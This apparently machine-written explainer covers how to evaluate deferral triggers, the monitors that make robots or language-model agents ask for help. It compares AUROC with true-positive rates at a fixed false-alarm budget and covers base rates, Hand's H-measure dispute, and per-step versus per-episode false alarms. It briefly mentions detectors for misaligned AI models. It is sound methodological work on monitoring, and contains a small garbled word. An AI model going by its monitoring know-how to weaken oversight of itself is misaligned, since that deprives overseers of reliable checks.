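# Fixed False-Alarm Budgets and AUROC in Judging When an Agent Should Ask for Help

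## What is a deferral trigger, and what counts as a false alarm?

A deferral trigger is a rule that monitors an automated agent as it works and calls for help, or hands over control, when a score crosses a threshold. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model using software tools on a long task, and the helper may be a person or a stronger system. Engineers add these triggers because a trained agent keeps choosing actions when conditions fall outside the range it was trained on, and its ordinary output may not show that those actions have become bad.

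Helping an agent takes effort, so an operator can tolerate only so many needless requests. The highest rate the operator accepts is the false-alarm budget. Researchers mostly rank detectors by AUROC instead, which covers every possible threshold. To compare the two, we need to define exactly what a detector measures and, less obviously, which alarms count as false.

### A lander that can call an expert

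In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a small simulated task in which a craft has to settle gently on a pad. At each step the agent receives eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rotation and two flags for leg contact) and either fires one of three engines or does nothing. They trained it with rewards (reinforcement learning) until it solved the task reliably, and then froze it. In some test flights they altered the physics from step 166 onwards, out of at most 500 steps, without notifying the agent. The alteration made every change of state larger, by a factor of 2.2 at their severity setting of 0.8, as if the craft's mass or engine gain had shifted.

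One of the detectors works as follows. A group of neural networks learns from fault-free flights to predict the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state and action. During a test flight each network $m$ draws several predictions $\hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1}$, and the score is the squared distance from the real next state to the nearest of them:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \left\| s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \right\|^2$$

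A large $z_t$ means that even the closest guess missed, so $z_t$ is a novelty score. The benchmark has no expert pilot, but suppose we add one, human or program, who takes the controls whenever $z_t$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study this kind of arrangement in other simulated tasks, where a "novice" decides at every step whether to act or yield.

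One complete flight is an episode, or rollout. A flight without the fault is a nominal rollout, though other studies use "nominal" for rollouts that succeed. Step 166 is the onset of trouble. Steps from the onset onward are positives, and steps of fault-free flights are negatives. The true-positive rate (TPR) at a given $\tau$ is the share of positives that score $\tau$ or more, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that do. One can also count whole episodes instead of steps, but the resulting rates can differ widely when the detector can err at any of 500 steps in a flight.

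Suppose that three steps after the onset score 9, 6 and 4, and four fault-free steps score 7, 4, 3 and 1. Lowering the threshold through these values gives:

| Threshold $\tau$ | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots TPR against FPR, starting at zero for both, with straight lines joining the points. AUROC is the area under this curve. Adding the area in strips from left to right gives 1/12 + 5/24 + 1/2 = 19/24, or about 0.79.

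Counting pairs gives the same number and is easier to remember. Three positives and four negatives make twelve pairs. The positive score of 9 is higher than all four negative scores. The 6 is higher than every negative score except the 7. The 4 is higher than the 3 and the 1, and ties with the other 4, which counts as half. The total is 9.5 out of 12, or 0.79. AUROC is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counted as half, and a detector whose scores carry no information gets 0.5. On the real lander, Mittag and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.927 for the prediction-error score when the fault multiplies each change by 2.2, and 0.608 when the factor is only 1.15.

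A lander in service occupies one row of such a table, its operating point, and the 0.79 does not reveal which.

### Novelty, failure and usefulness

The benchmark counts every step after the onset as a positive, whether or not the lander goes on to crash. This treats the detector's task as noticing novel conditions. Under the mild fault, where everything moves 15 per cent further than expected, an alarm is therefore correct even if the craft still lands on the pad. If the task were to foresee failure, that alarm would be false because no failure was coming. It would also be false if the task were to ask only where help would improve the result, unless the expert would have landed noticeably better.

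In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) distinguished novelty from error in image classifiers. "Out of distribution", in this literature, means unlike the training data. When they doubled the brightness of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 94 to 80 per cent. A detector that flags all the brightened photographs as out of distribution therefore rejects four correct answers for every wrong one. Failing to flag an error is worse for safety. They also simulated a perfect novelty detector, one that never confuses a familiar image with an unfamiliar one, and measured the share of the classifier's errors it would catch. The median share was below 93 per cent even when the unfamiliar images showed classes the network had never learned, which is the easiest case for such a detector. The errors it missed were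 on ordinary, familiar-looking images.

An agent makes hundreds of predictions that depend on one another, while a classifier makes one at a time, so the percentages do not carry over to agents, though the pattern seems to. *RoboMD* (2024), a paper on finding weak spots in robot policies, reports that many failures occur inside the training distribution and that not every unfamiliar input leads to a failure.

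*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) aims for a novelty detector that ignores changes irrelevant to the task. If a drone's flying does not depend on colour or lighting, for example, repainted walls should not trigger its detector, but denser obstacles should. The paper counts new surroundings as out of distribution only if the policy's expected cost there is higher than in training. Thisллows it to bound both false alarms and missed detections, but the detector needs the measured cost of several finished flights. It can therefore be used to judge a new building, but not to decide at step 200 of the current flight whether to ask for help.

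Detectors that must raise an alarm mid-episode usually rely on a proxy for failure. FIPER, the method of *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), measures novelty in the robot policy's internal encoding of camera images, on the grounds that novelty there is more indicative of failure than novelty in the raw images. It also aggregates the novelty score over a window of recent steps, because several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to produce errors that compound.

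Foreseeing failure is still not the same as knowing that help will help. The lander may be so low and so fast that no pilot could save it. An alarm at that point predicts the crash perfectly and buys nothing. Help can also do damage, as Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found with language-model agents. They trained a critic, a small model that reads the agent's steps and estimates the chance of failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or passed it a warning. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of would-be successes that it ruins. Then

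$$\Delta\text{Success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, $r$ was about 12 per cent and $d$ about 56 per cent, so intervening could pay only for an agent that failed more than 82 per cent of the time. (This one did, at 89 per cent.) On a question-answering benchmark the agent MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64 per cent success to 38.5 at best once the critic could interrupt it, while another agent, GLM-4.7, lost nothing under the gentlest variant.

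The critic was somewhat weaker on MiniMax's runs than on the others, with an AUROC of 0.897, so the detector was part of the problem. Also, the agent in these experiments carried on with the task itself after receiving a warning or having a move taken back. An expert who takes over the lander's controls should ruin far fewer good flights, but $d$ will seldom be zero, and a novelty score doesn't measure it.

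Usefulness is the target operators care about, but it is also the hardest to label. Judging whether a request was needless requires knowing how the episode would have gone without it. Vasudev and colleagues ran every task with and without the critic, which is possible on a benchmark but not in a warehouse. People also find it hard to tell exactly when an AI agent needs help, which is why Danesh and colleagues decided against using human judges as a standard of comparison.

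Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, nevertheless trained a robot to ask for help based on something close to how useful that help would be. The robot explores tunnels and rough ground, and a remote operator can set waypoints for it when it gets stuck. The model learns from logged missions to estimate how much progress the robot will make alone and how much is likely to follow a human's intervention, and it learns a request policy at the same time. The robot mostly asks for help in places where it can do little alone and where help has tended to work. The team replayed 40 situations in simulation, with and without intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with intervention, so it would not have made all of the progress that followed a request on its own.

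### What a needless request costs, and a missed one

The same team tested the policy on a real four-legged robot with twenty participants, who supervised the robot while checking its object detections. The team compared the policy with a fixed rule that raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. Over a ten-minute session, the fixed rule produced an average of 17.0 alerts and the learned policy 10.7. The share of alerts that led to an intervention and then to measurable progress was 0.47 under the fixed rule and 0.63 under the learned policy. Participants also rated their workload lower with the learned policy, and the robot covered more ground. The sample was small and mostly novices, and some of these differences were barely statistically significant.

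If an alert must be useful to count as correct, about half of the fixed rule's alerts were false alarms. That is a share of all alerts, whereas the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of moments needing no help at which the rule raised an alert anyway. Because a session contains thousands of such moments, a rule can have a tiny FPR even when half its alerts are false alarms.

Those calls most directly take up the operator's time. They also interrupt other work, which *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) identifies as a particular burden for people who work beside the robot and have jobs of their own. Jiang and colleagues add alert fatigue: operators who get too many poorly timed requests stop giving them proper attention, even when a request is justified. Danesh and colleagues represent all these burdens as a single penalty. Each step under expert control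 subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step, so at $\alpha = 1$ a novice that hands over the whole task ends up with roughly zero reward. They acknowledge that the real burden varies with the context and the time of day.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog, so some answers came late and added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, so outsiders cannot tell how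 many were needless, but the company responded by letting the cars proceed more decisively. The dark signals were a case of harmless novelty, since they were unusual but the cars could mostly handle them. The requests still caused delays because the power failure set off many at once, and each one lengthened the wait for the others.

Failing to ask for help can also do harm. The lander may crash if it does not call, and a late call can leave a robot idle for a long time or beyond recovery. In the study with twenty participants, workload was highest in the sessions without alerts, when people had to keep watching the robot themselves. Stopping to wait for an answer is not always safe either. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a legged robot frozen in mid-stride may fall over, so a false alarm can cause the accident that the trigger was meant to prevent. The survey also describes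 ThriftyDAgger, a method that requests help in states that are novel or risky, where risk is a learned estimate of the chance of failure. When ten people used it to supervise simulated robots while playing a memory game, both the robots and the people performed better than with the next-best methods.

### Why the threshold has to be fixed beforehand

Someone has to choose the threshold $\tau$ before take-off and keep it fixed during the flight. At step 200, the lander either calls the expert or does not, so it cannot average the results over every threshold. It also cannot use the threshold that would have worked best, because that is only known after the flight.

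That person usually has no examples of the failures to come. Guérin and colleagues describe this as the common setting for neural-network monitors, which engineers fit only to ordinary data. In the problem Danesh and colleagues study, the novice has access to neither the expert nor the test conditions while it learns when to yield. A team that has labelled failures can train a predictor on them, as with the critic for language-model agents. *RoboMD* notes that such a predictor depends heavily on how varied and complete the recorded failures are, and the faults that matter are often missing from the records.

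Nominal rollouts, by contrast, are easy to collect. Mittag and colleagues fit their detectors on thirty fault-free flights and set most thresholds at a high percentile of the scores on such flights. For the prediction-error score, they used the highest value seen on held-out fault-free data. Operators state a budget in false alarms because fault-free flights are enough to estimate how often a given $\tau$ would call the expert unnecessarily. These flights can't be used to estimate how often it would catch a fault, so the TPR stays unknown until faults occur.

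## Why can a detector with a high AUROC make a poor trigger?

Unlike the lander's operator, researchers who build a benchmark have faults to test on, so they could report the TPR at the false-alarm rate an operator would accept. Instead, they usually put the AUROC first. The AUROC can rank two detectors in the opposite order from that TPR, because nearly all of it comes from false-alarm rates at which nobody would run a trigger.

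### An average over every false-alarm rate

Let $u$ stand for the FPR, and let $\text{TPR}(u)$ be the share of positives that a detector catches at the threshold with that FPR. The area under the ROC curve is then

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}(u)\,du .$$

Since $u$ runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the unweighted average of the TPR over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100 per cent. Rates below 5 per cent can add at most 0.05 to the total. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that false-positive rates above 50 per cent supply more than half of the area, although no practical user would work there.

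Take two invented detectors that score whole episodes, with straight lines joining the points of their ROC curves:

| FPR | TPR of detector A | TPR of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the strips for A gives 0.0025 + 0.081 + 0.792, or about 0.876. For B, the area up to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is 0.015 and the rest is 0.76, which makes 0.775. A is the better detector by AUROC, but with a false-alarm budget of 5 per cent, B catches 60 per cent of the episodes that need help and A catches 10 per cent. The part of the curve within that budget makes up only 0.3 per cent of A's area and 2 per cent of B's.

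A curve gets A's shape when a small group of harmless episodes scores higher than nearly all the real failures. Waymo's dark traffic signals might have produced such a group if episodes were scored by novelty. Once the threshold drops below that group's scores, A catches almost all the failures, and it overtakes B at an FPR of about 14 per cent. A is the better choice for an operator who can accept one false alarm in every five nominal episodes.

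How much does an AUROC guarantee at a given budget $\alpha$? Up to $\alpha$ the TPR is at most $\text{TPR}(\alpha)$, and beyond it at most 1. The area is therefore no larger than $\alpha\,\text{TPR}(\alpha) + (1-\alpha)$, which rearranges to

$$\text{TPR}(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{\alpha}.$$

A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 or less may catch nothing at all at a 5 per cent false-alarm budget. An AUROC of 0.99 guarantees a TPR of at least 80 per cent at that budget, but guarantees nothing at a budget of 1 per cent. Real detectors seldom come near these worst cases, but the AUROC of 0.94 that Vasudev and colleagues report for their critic does not by itself guarantee any minimum TPR at 5 per cent.

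Crossing curves are also common. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects them when similar detectors are compared, because their curves are similar and one will rarely lie above the other along its whole length. He cites a comparison of classifiers on ten standard datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

Hand also describes a repair for curves like A's, which rises more steeply after an FPR of 5 per cent than before it. Suppose the operator sets A's threshold at an FPR of 20 per cent and then ignores three out of every four alarms at random. The FPR falls to 5 per cent and the TPR to 24.5 per cent, which is better than the 10 per cent A achieves when its threshold is set directly at an FPR of 5 per cent. This is still well below B's TPR, and few operators would want a trigger that discards most of its alarms at random.

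### What the base rate adds

The ROC curve plots only rates within each group, so it doesn't show how many episodes need help. Suppose that 20 episodes in 1,000 do. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, B raises an alarm in 12 of those 20 and in 49 of the 980 nominal episodes, so its precision (the share of alarms that are right) is about one in five. A also raises 49 false alarms but catches only 2 of the 20, so an operator would answer about 25 calls for each real one. Moving A to a 20 per cent false-alarm rate catches nearly all 20 but raises 196 false alarms.

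With $\pi$ for the share of episodes that need help, the ratio of true to false alarms is

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

Here the first factor is 1/49. For half of the alarms to be right, the TPR must be 49 times the FPR, but B's is only 12 times. A detector that catches 60 per cent of the episodes that need help would need an FPR of about 1.2 per cent for half of its alarms to be right. When trouble is this rare, a false-alarm budget of 5 per cent leaves the operator with mostly needless calls.

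This complaint applies to fixed-FPR figures as much as to AUROC. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) criticises privacy researchers for reporting the TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent or less without accounting for how rare positives usually are. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR because the share of positives is often unknown and these two rates do not depend on it. The two positions are easy to reconcile for a deferral trigger. When few episodes need help, nearly all of them are nominal, so the FPR times the number of episodes gives roughly the number of needless calls, whatever the exact value of $\pi$. Precision needs an estimate of $\pi$, and it affects whether people will keep answering the calls. It can't be the only target, because a trigger that fires once a year and happens to be right has perfect precision but misses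 nearly every episode that needs help.

### Hand's objection to AUROC, and the reply

Crossing curves were a familiar weakness of AUROC by 2009. Hand goes further and argues that AUROC is an incoherent measure of how well a detector classifies, because it in effect judges each detector by a different standard.

His argument starts from costs. Say that a missed episode costs $c_m$ and a false alarm $c_f$. The average loss per episode at a given threshold is

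$$\pi\,c_m\,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\,c_f\,\text{FPR}.$$

For each ratio of $c_m$ to $c_f$, some threshold minimizes this loss. Operators rarely know the ratio, but they may have a rough idea of it, which a distribution over possible ratios can represent. Averaging the minimum loss over that distribution gives a single figure of merit. Hand showed that one choice of distribution leads to AUROC. If the thresholds follow the distribution of the detector's scores over positives and negatives combined, and $c_m$ and $c_f$ are scaled to sum to 1, the average loss equals $2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC})$.

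The trouble is that the spread of scores belongs to the detector. Translated back into costs, it yields a different set of beliefs about costs for each detector. The two invented detectors show how different. Along a straight stretch of an ROC curve all points are equally good at exactly one cost ratio, $(1-\pi)/(\pi \times \text{slope})$, and AUROC gives that ratio a weight equal to the share of all scores that fall on the stretch. With 2 per cent of episodes needing help, and with A's dent repaired, the arithmetic comes out like this:

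| Detector | Weight | Cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 10 |
| A | 78% | 1,960 |
| B | 6% | 4 |
| B | 94% | 116 |

Comparing the two areas thus means judging A mostly as if a missed failure were as bad as about 2,000 needless calls, and B mostly as if it were as bad as about 100. But how bad a missed failure is depends on the lander and its cargo, not on which detector is on board. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, later reached the same conclusion from the share of cases that a classifier gets right, without mentioning costs.

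Hand's remedy, the H measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every detector. His default distribution is symmetrical and peaks at equal costs. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes an asymmetrical default for problems in which one class is much rarer, and acknowledges that no choice can be fully objective across all problems.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra and reject one of his premises. He assumes that the operator always finds the best threshold for the costs in force. They think this too optimistic, since many users have never heard of ROC curves and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. In their version, the operator takes the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold, and the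 balance of costs is drawn separately, with all values equally likely. If both classes carry equal weight, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{2}+\frac{1}{4}.$$

Both distributions are now the same for every detector, so the incoherence disappears. Even a perfect detector has an expected loss of 1/4, because a random threshold wastes much of its ability. They add that the H measure is closely related to an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its hump-shaped distribution is no less arbitrary than a flat one.

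The reply does show that AUROC can be read as a consistent average. But taking a random episode's score as the threshold makes every share of flagged episodes, from none to all, equally likely. Hand and Anagnostopoulos consider that assumption rarely, if ever, appropriate. They also discuss a case that closely resembles a deferral trigger, in which a clinic or fraud office can investigate only a certain share of cases. If that share is not yet known, averaging over possible shares makes sense and AUROC is coherent. If it is known, they recommend counting the errors at that share instead of using AUROC. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), on the other side of the dispute, give much the same advice, which is to choose thresholds using what is known about the conditions of use and compare the resulting losses. An operator with a false-alarm budget knows a good deal about those conditions,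 so for this purpose the dispute is mostly settled against AUROC.

### The alternatives, applied to the same two detectors

Several other measures are in use, and they split over which detector is better.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.876 | 0.775 | A |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 0.10 | 0.60 | B |
| FPR at 95% TPR (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.88 | A |
| Partial AUROC up to 5% FPR, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | B |
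| Precision-recall area, 2% of episodes needing help | 0.07 | 0.14 | B |

**TPR at a fixed FPR** measures how well a detector performs within a false-alarm budget. One finds the lowest threshold whose FPR on nominal data stays within the budget, and reports the TPR there. The practice comes from computer security, where Carlini and colleagues describe it as typical of many areas. They applied it to membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The simplest attack guesses "yes" when the model's error on the record is small. When Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier, it was right 60 per cent of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. But it identified no members at an FPR of 0.1 per cent, and did no better than chance at any FPR below 20 per cent. It was right for only 48 per cent of the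 1 per cent of images that looked most like members, but for all of the 1 per cent that looked least like them.

So the attack's score could confidently identify non-members, but not members. A detector can likewise get a good AUROC by confidently identifying the episodes that are fine. *ImpMIA* (2025), a later paper on these attacks, compares two with AUROCs of about 0.81. At a very low FPR, one found 2.76 per cent of the members and the other found far fewer.

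*PSA*, a forum post by a writer with a background in privacy research, urges people who build detectors for misaligned AI models to do the same. It recommends reporting the TPR at false-positive rates of 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent, and drawing ROC curves on logarithmic axes so that the left-hand end is visible. The post responds to detectors whose AUROCs all lay between 0.97 and 0.99, too close to compare.

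The analogy with security holds only in part. An attacker who can expose a few people with certainty has succeeded, even if he misses the rest, but a trigger that catches only a few failures has mostly failed, however certain it is of them. Operators of robots and software agents therefore have less reason to use an FPR of 0.1 per cent or lower, and should set it by the number of calls their staff can answer.

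**FPR at 95 per cent TPR** is common in research on out-of-distribution detection. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, define it as the chance that an ordinary example raises a false alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the anomalies. They use it because a single strict threshold separates strong detectors more clearly than an average does, and because catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms is valuable in practice. It suits an operator who must miss very little and will accept however many false alarms that brings. A budget instead fixes the false-alarm rate and lets the share of positives caught vary. Setting the threshold for 95 per cent TPR also requires a representative collection of positives, which the lander's operator does not have. On the two invented detectors, this measure strongly favours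 A, at 19 per cent against 88, although both rates exceed a 5 per cent budget.

The name "FPR at 95 per cent TPR" is also ambiguous. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat the unfamiliar images as the positives, others treat the familiar ones as the positives, and a few never say which. If the familiar images are the positives, the metric is the share of unfamiliar images the detector misses when it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the familiar ones. This equals one minus the TPR at 5 per cent FPR, in the sense used here. A would then score 90 per cent and B 40 per cent, which reverses their ranking.

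**Partial AUROC** restricts the integral to a chosen FPR range, such as 0 to 5 per cent. Statisticians proposed versions of it as early as 1989. *LeakBoost* (2026), also on membership inference, reports it next to the TPR at low FPR and argues that partial AUROC is more stable because it summarises a stretch of the curve rather than a single point. It is still an average over budgets, most of them stricter than the one the operator has set. A detector might catch half of the positives at an FPR near zero and no more until its FPR has passed 5 per cent. Its partial AUROC would be close to 0.50, well above B's 0.30, but an operator with a 5 per cent budget would catch more positives with B.

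**Precision-recall area** (AUPRC, or AUPR) averages the precision over all values of the TPR, which this literature calls recall. When a negative is ranked just above a positive, swapping the two raises both AUROC and AUPRC. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, whereas AUPRC rises more if the pair is near the top. This emphasis suits a trigger, which fires on high scores.

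In one comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, different measures rank two detectors differently. On a network trained on small photographs in ten classes, an added output that estimates the network's confidence had a higher AUROC than the baseline (86.9 against 84.4 per cent) and a lower FPR at 95 per cent TPR (38.7 against 49.3). Its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was lower, at 48.6 against 51.9, which suggests that it did worse among the highest scores. But AUPRC depends on the mix of the test set, which here had one anomaly for every five ordinary images. With equal numbers of both kinds of episode, A and B would have almost the same AUPRC, at 0.78 and 0.81. Like the other areas, AUPRC also does not refer to any particular budget.

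**AUTC**, the area under the threshold curve, is the proposal of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. They scale all scores to lie between 0 and 1, plot the FPR and the share of missed positives against the threshold, and average the two areas under those curves. Low values are good. The aim is to reward a wide gap between the two groups of scores, so that a slightly misplaced threshold does little harm. AUROC ignores the gap, because it depends only on the order of the scores. (For the same reason the ROC curves of A and B are not enough to work out their AUTC.)

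It is a sensible aim, but the same paper contains a case in which AUTC points the wrong way for an operator with a budget. ODIN and SNGP are two published detectors, here applied to networks trained on the ten-class photographs:

| Unfamiliar images | Detector | AUROC | AUTC | Missed at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | ODIN | 0.991 | 0.336 | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | SNGP | 0.974 | 0.264 | 14.1% |
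| SVHN (house numbers) | ODIN | 0.899 | 0.404 | 50.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | SNGP | 0.991 | 0.183 | 5.0% |

On the objects, SNGP has the better AUTC but misses more than three times as many as the other detector, and AUROC ranks the two correctly. On the house numbers, SNGP is better by every measure, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 still misses half. Rescaling the scores, for instance by squaring them, also changes AUTC, even if every alarm stays the same. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also reporting the error rates at a fixed threshold.

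A detector can also get a misleadingly high AUROC if it changes the classifier it watches, and none of these measures prevents this. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that some detectors require such changes, for example a different training objective. The changed classifier makes different mistakes, so each detector is in effect scored on its own test set. If the change makes the classifier worse by adding mistakes that are easy to spot, the AUROC goes up. The paper proposes measuring the error rate among the cases the detector lets through, averaged over all thresholds. This counts the added mistakes against the detector, but it shares AUROC's problem of averaging over thresholds, and the paper acknowledges that some uses call for a single operating point. For an agent, the corresponding precaution is to report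 how often the agent fails with each monitor installed.

### The case for AUROC, and the trouble with fixed-FPR figures

AUROC has advantages, and Hand lists several before criticizing it. It is a single number, it involves no choice by the user, and two researchers with the same data will get the same result. Someone comparing early ideas for a detector has no operator to ask about false-alarm budgets and doesn't know how much harm a missed failure will do. AUROC is still useful at that stage. In the lander benchmark, for example, it is much higher under the severe fault than under the mild one, which shows, without an invented budget, that the detector's score responds to the size of the fault.

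AUROC is also steadier in small samples, because every positive and every negative contributes to it. In a test set with the 20 episodes that need help and the 980 that do not, the standard error (roughly the typical error from random sampling) is about 0.07 for B's AUROC and 0.02 for A's. For B's TPR at the 5 per cent point, it is about 0.11, even if the threshold is exactly right. A detector with a measured TPR of 60 per cent could easily have a true rate of 45 or 75 per cent. Benchmarks for agents often have few failures of each kind, so a ranking by TPR at a fixed FPR may be largely noise.

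The threshold also has sampling error, because it depends only on the highest-scoring nominal episodes. At a false-alarm budget of 5 per cent, 49 of the 980 nominal episodes score above it. At 0.1 per cent only about one does, so a single odd episode can substantially change both the threshold and the reported TPR.

Which detector does better also depends on the false-alarm budget. B is far ahead at 5 per cent, A is slightly ahead at 15, and at 20 A catches 98 per cent against B's 66. An author who picks the budget after seeing the curves can therefore make either detector win. Carlini and colleagues advise always publishing the whole curve on logarithmic axes along with any single figure, which removes most of the temptation to pick a favourable budget, and naming the budget before the test removes the rest.

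The easiest weakness to overlook is how the threshold was set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that benchmarks often set it separately for each collection of unfamiliar images, using the same images on which they report the result. A deployed detector has one threshold for all its inputs. They recommend setting it on familiar data, or on a separate collection of unfamiliar images kept out of the final test, and then keeping it fixed. With its threshold set to flag 5 per cent of familiar images, ODIN missed 50.9 per cent of the house numbers. When they tuned the threshold on a separate collection of unfamiliar photographs, the misses fell to 17.0 per cent, but the FPR rose to 19.6 per cent, about four times the budget.

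Even a figure that looks like a budget, such as "TPR at 5 per cent FPR", may come from a threshold set on the nominal part of the test data, which makes the FPR 5 per cent by construction. A locked threshold, chosen on other nominal rollouts, might give an FPR of 3 or 8 per cent on the test data, and the TPR would shift as well. Readers can tell which kind of figure they have only if the paper reports the FPR that the locked threshold produced on the test data.

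## What happens to a false-alarm rate when an episode has many steps?

An FPR of 5 per cent on the test data may be well within an operator's budget or far outside it, depending on whether the researchers counted flights or steps. If they counted flights, the lander calls its expert needlessly on one fault-free flight in twenty. If they counted steps, the lander would call at an average of 25 steps in a fault-free flight of 500 steps, and nearly every flight may include a call.

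### From one step to a whole episode

Let $p$ be the chance that a step of a nominal episode crosses the threshold, and let the episode have $n$ steps. Suppose for now that the steps are independent. Each step stays below the threshold with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ of them do so with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p$ at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 per cent for 10 steps, 64 per cent for 20 and 99.4 per cent for 100. Keeping the chance for the whole episode at $\alpha$ requires a per-step rate of $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n}$, which is close to $\alpha/n$. With a budget of 5 per cent, that is about 0.05 per cent for 100 steps and about 0.01 per cent for the lander's 500. Thirty fault-free flights contain 15,000 steps, and only one or two would score above a threshold set at the lander's rate, which is too few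 to set it reliably.

Steps in a real episode are not independent, and without that assumption $p$ and $n$ give only a range. An episode with a crossing at step 1 is an episode with a false alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is at least $p$. It is also at most the sum of the chances for the separate steps:

$$p \;\le\; P(\text{at least one false alarm}) \;\le\; \min(1,\,np).$$

Both ends of the range can occur. If the score depends only on something fixed at take-off, such as the weight of the cargo, it crosses the threshold at every step or at none, and the chance of a false alarm in the episode is $p$. If every 20-step episode has exactly one crossing, at a random step, then $p$ is 5 per cent and every episode has a false alarm. Independence gives 64 per cent, so it is not the worst case. An operator who wants a guarantee under any dependence can set the per-step rate to $\alpha/n$.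 For 100 steps this is 0.050 per cent, barely below the 0.051 per cent allowed under independence. The main drawback of $\alpha/n$ is that when scores are strongly correlated, it makes the threshold much stricter than necessary, so faults are missed.

The formula also uses the same $p$ at every step. Mittag and colleagues checked this on the lander by labelling the steps after 166 in fault-free flights as if a fault had begun there, then computing the AUROC. A detector whose scores stay level would get about 0.5. One detector, which measures how fast neighbouring trajectories drift apart, got 0.812, and five others got between 0.64 and 0.68. All six detectors' scores rise later in a normal flight, so with a single threshold most of the false alarms will probably come late.

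### Clusters, and how to count them

The lander at step 201 is almost where it was at step 200, so if one step looks odd, the next usually does too. Some detectors strengthen this effect by smoothing their scores. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) average each score over the last 20 steps. Neighbouring scores then share 19 of their 20 terms, and one very odd step can keep the score high for 20 steps. At medium fault severity, smoothing raised AUROC by 0.040, while giving the detector the agent's actions raised it by about 0.010.

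Correlation changes how crossings are spread over episodes but leaves their expected number at $np$, because expectations add even when steps are dependent. With 100 steps and $p$ at 5 per cent, the average is five crossings per episode. Nearly every episode might have about five, or four episodes in five might have none and the fifth 25. The second pattern would be far easier to live with, but the per-step FPR is the same in both cases.

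The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one. Suppose the score in a nominal episode crosses the threshold at step 12, steps 40 to 43, steps 45 and 46, and step 80. That is eight false alarms if each step counts separately, four if each run of consecutive steps counts once, and one if the whole episode counts once.

| Counting rule | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Every step above the threshold | 8 |
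| Every onset (a step above the threshold after one below it) | 4 |
| An alarm only after two consecutive crossings | 2 |
| The same, with a five-step pause after each alarm | 1 |

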